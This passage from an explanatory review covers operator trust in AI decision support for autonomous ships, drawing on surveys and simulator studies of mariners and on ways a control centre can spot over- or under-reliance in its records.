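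Explanations improved people's understanding of a system more consistently than they increased trust in it. Trust also depended on whether the system was reliable and predictable, whether it helped with the task, and what its users already believed. An explanation can be good even if its effect on trust is weak, because a clear explanation of a bad decision should make an operator trust that decision less.

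The evidence differs between types of explanation:

- **Reasons.** Participants in one study named the factors behind a recommendation, and the weight of each factor, as critical to their trust.
- **Alternatives.** Researchers who simulated decision support with electronic charts and AIS concluded that other possible actions should be easy for the operator to carry out.
- **Confidence.** Several designs show how certain the software is about its own readings or about another ship's predicted path. Zhang and colleagues expect this to make the system easier to understand, but present little evidence of its effect on operators.
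- **Rule compliance.** Some designs name the collision rule behind a decision and score how well the manoeuvre complies with it. Most of the support for such displays comes from simulations.

The review concludes that showing operators a system's reasons, confidence and ranked alternatives helps them understand it and match their trust to its performance. Its detailed findings support the claim about understanding better than the one about trust. Many of the designs were still concepts or computer simulations, and little evidence came from working ships. One of the reviewed studies found that most guidelines on trust and transparency were based on their authors' experience, and described them as "unvalidated guidance". Adding information to the screen didn't consistently improve situational awareness.

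An explanation that names the collision rule can also look convincing when it is wrong. If the tracking program has the wrong course for another ship, the software may correctly apply the crossing rule to what is really a head-on encounter. An operator would probably notice the error only if they could compare the estimated course with the radar or camera picture.

Zhang and colleagues propose adjusting the amount of explanation to the danger and the operator's workload. In an urgent encounter, the screen might show only the main threat and the recommended turn. On a quiet passage, it could add the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. This could prevent overload, but the software would have to estimate accurately how busy the operator was.

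### What mariners think of an AI assistant

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports an online survey of professional mariners and nautical students, conducted between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those 66 were captains or officers of the watch.

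Participants saw still pictures of a chart display and AIS data, and wrote down what concerned them and what they would do. They then saw the same situation with a recommendation from a "maritime assistant", which also showed how important rudder and speed were to its decision. The rules were clear in one scenario, while the other was harder to judge, with four other ships, a fishing boat and a buoy nearby. The assistant's recommendation was always correct.

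Participants trusted the assistant cautiously, and almost equally in both scenarios. On a five-point scale, they generally disagreed that it was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about statements expressing trust in it. Few changed their decision after seeing its recommendation. Trust didn't differ significantly with age or sea experience.

In their comments, participants valued the assistant for saving time, building a picture of the traffic and giving young officers confidence. They also feared that officers would stop thinking for themselves and that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic. Others worried about faulty sensors, false satellite positions and encounters that develop through several stages.

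The participants mostly judged the situations correctly without help, so they had little reason to change their decisions. Because the assistant never made a mistake, the study couldn't show whether they would have caught one. The study is therefore evidence about mariners' attitudes, but not about whether their trust matches the assistant's performance. Still pictures also put less pressure on people than a moving encounter, and the 100 people who didn't finish may have had different views.

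### The crews of other ships

The crew of a passing ship also has to decide how far to trust an unmanned vessel, usually without training on its software. Many seafarers start with doubts. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here’s why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) reports a study by the Norwegian University of Science and Technology that identified 12 reasons for low trust among captains and mates on Norwegian ships. They worried about technical safety but weren't critical of the technology itself.

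Such doubts may affect how people steer. In *Decision-Making While Interacting With Unmanned Vessels*, Conceição, Sousa and colleagues (2023) gave 110 people, mostly Portuguese naval cadets and officers, six encounters to resolve on a computer. A further stage put 33 participants through similar encounters in a simulator. The researchers explained the relevant collision rule before each case and varied only whether the other ship was manned, unmanned or of unknown type.

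In the simulator, participants tended to leave more distance and time when the other ship was unmanned or unknown than when it was manned. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers would have needed more participants for each case to be sure of them. Participants' stated confidence in autonomous ships, which averaged 3.2 out of 5, didn't predict how they behaved.

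Leaving extra room for an unfamiliar ship is sensible in open water, but in a busy channel, a ship that swings wide of an unmanned vessel may come too close to a third ship. The unmanned ship's software could also predict this manoeuvre badly if engineers developed it from encounters between crewed ships. Trials should therefore include crews who know the ship they are meeting is unmanned. Conceição and colleagues also want a clear way to identify such ships, because the simulator results were clearest for vessels of unknown type.

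Other crews could also come to rely too much on unmanned ships. If these ships always gave way, crews might learn to expect it and stop giving way themselves. The experiment didn't test for this habit, which would probably take many encounters to develop.

An officer who is unsure what another ship intends can ask by radio. *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships* (Hodne, Skåden and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets an unmanned ship answer such calls without an operator. According to Boote's *How ship drones will soon communicate independently*, the researchers combined several AI models and compared the system with a human officer in the same simulated scenario. The system answered coherently but was less trustworthy to deal with than the officer.

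One reason for the distrust was that the researchers hadn't connected the system to the software that controls an autonomous ship, so some of its answers were wrong and didn't deserve trust. The system also seemed unable to collaborate, which would matter in the three-ship encounter, where the officers have to agree on a plan. The third reason was its flat, unnatural voice. A better voice would make the answers more convincing but no more accurate, and an officer who believed a false answer that the ship would turn right could be in more danger than one who got no answer. Designers should therefore connect the system to the ship's actual plans before improving its voice.

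### After a failure, an update or a quiet period

Research that Song and colleagues cite suggests that failures reduce trust more than successes build it. This can be reasonable, since operators may learn more from one serious failure than from another uneventful day. How far trust should fall depends on the length of the record and on whether the failure was expected. If tests predicted that the cameras would miss one small boat in 100, a single miss after 100 boats is no reason to trust them less. Five misses would be a reason, and so would one failure of a kind nobody had predicted.

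Operators should also reduce their trust only in the functions that the failure affects. If the camera system misclassifies a boat as a buoy, operators should check the ship's other reports of buoys, and how far it passes from them, until engineers find the cause. They have no reason to doubt its engine readings unless the same fault could affect those too.

After a software update, operators should rely on their experience only for functions that the update didn't change. This is difficult because operators who have learned to correct a fault may continue out of habit after engineers have fixed it, and so turn good proposals into bad ones. For example, if a new version turns away from other ships at 5 miles instead of 3, operators may think it is acting too early and override it, as the results of Song and colleagues' experiment suggest. Before the new version goes into service, the company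 could replay familiar encounters with both versions to show operators what has changed.

A quiet month at sea should increase operators' trust in the ship to follow a route, but not to handle a rescue. Operators also lose practice during quiet periods. Frizell and Weir (2024) warn in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* that highly autonomous warships could leave operators with little experience, then need their help in the most complex situations. After a quiet period, operators should therefore be less confident in their ability to take over, and may need time in a simulator before their next demanding shift.

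### Signs that trust has drifted

One study in the 2025 review recorded when, why and how operators switched to manual control, and included interviews with them afterwards. A control centre could use similar records to look for changes over time. Each sign in the table has at least one innocent explanation, so it is only a reason to investigate.

| What the records show | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
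|---|---|---|
| Operators accept proposals before they could have looked at the picture | Over-reliance | The proposals are routine and easy to reverse |
| Operators check no more often in fog than in clear weather | Over-reliance in fog | The ship has already slowed down and left traffic |
| Operators take control later each month | Over-reliance | An update has delayed the alerts |
| Reviews find that most overrides were unnecessary | Under-reliance | The overrides guard against rare but very serious errors |
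| One operator overrides far more often than the others | That operator trusts too little, or the others trust too much | That operator works the busiest shifts |

Real errors may be too rare to show whether operators would catch them. An operator who sees ten of the software's proposals per shift will meet a wrong one about once every five shifts if 2% are wrong, and about once every 100 shifts if 0.1% are wrong.

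The company can fill the gap by mixing known wrong proposals with good ones in a simulator. An operator who catches 10 of 20 wrong proposals has an estimated detection rate of 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The company would therefore need far more tests to compare individual operators than to judge a whole team.

Operators also have to feel free to act on their doubts during real shifts. If managers penalise every unnecessary override, operators may accept proposals they don't trust, and the records will show rising reliance even as trust falls.
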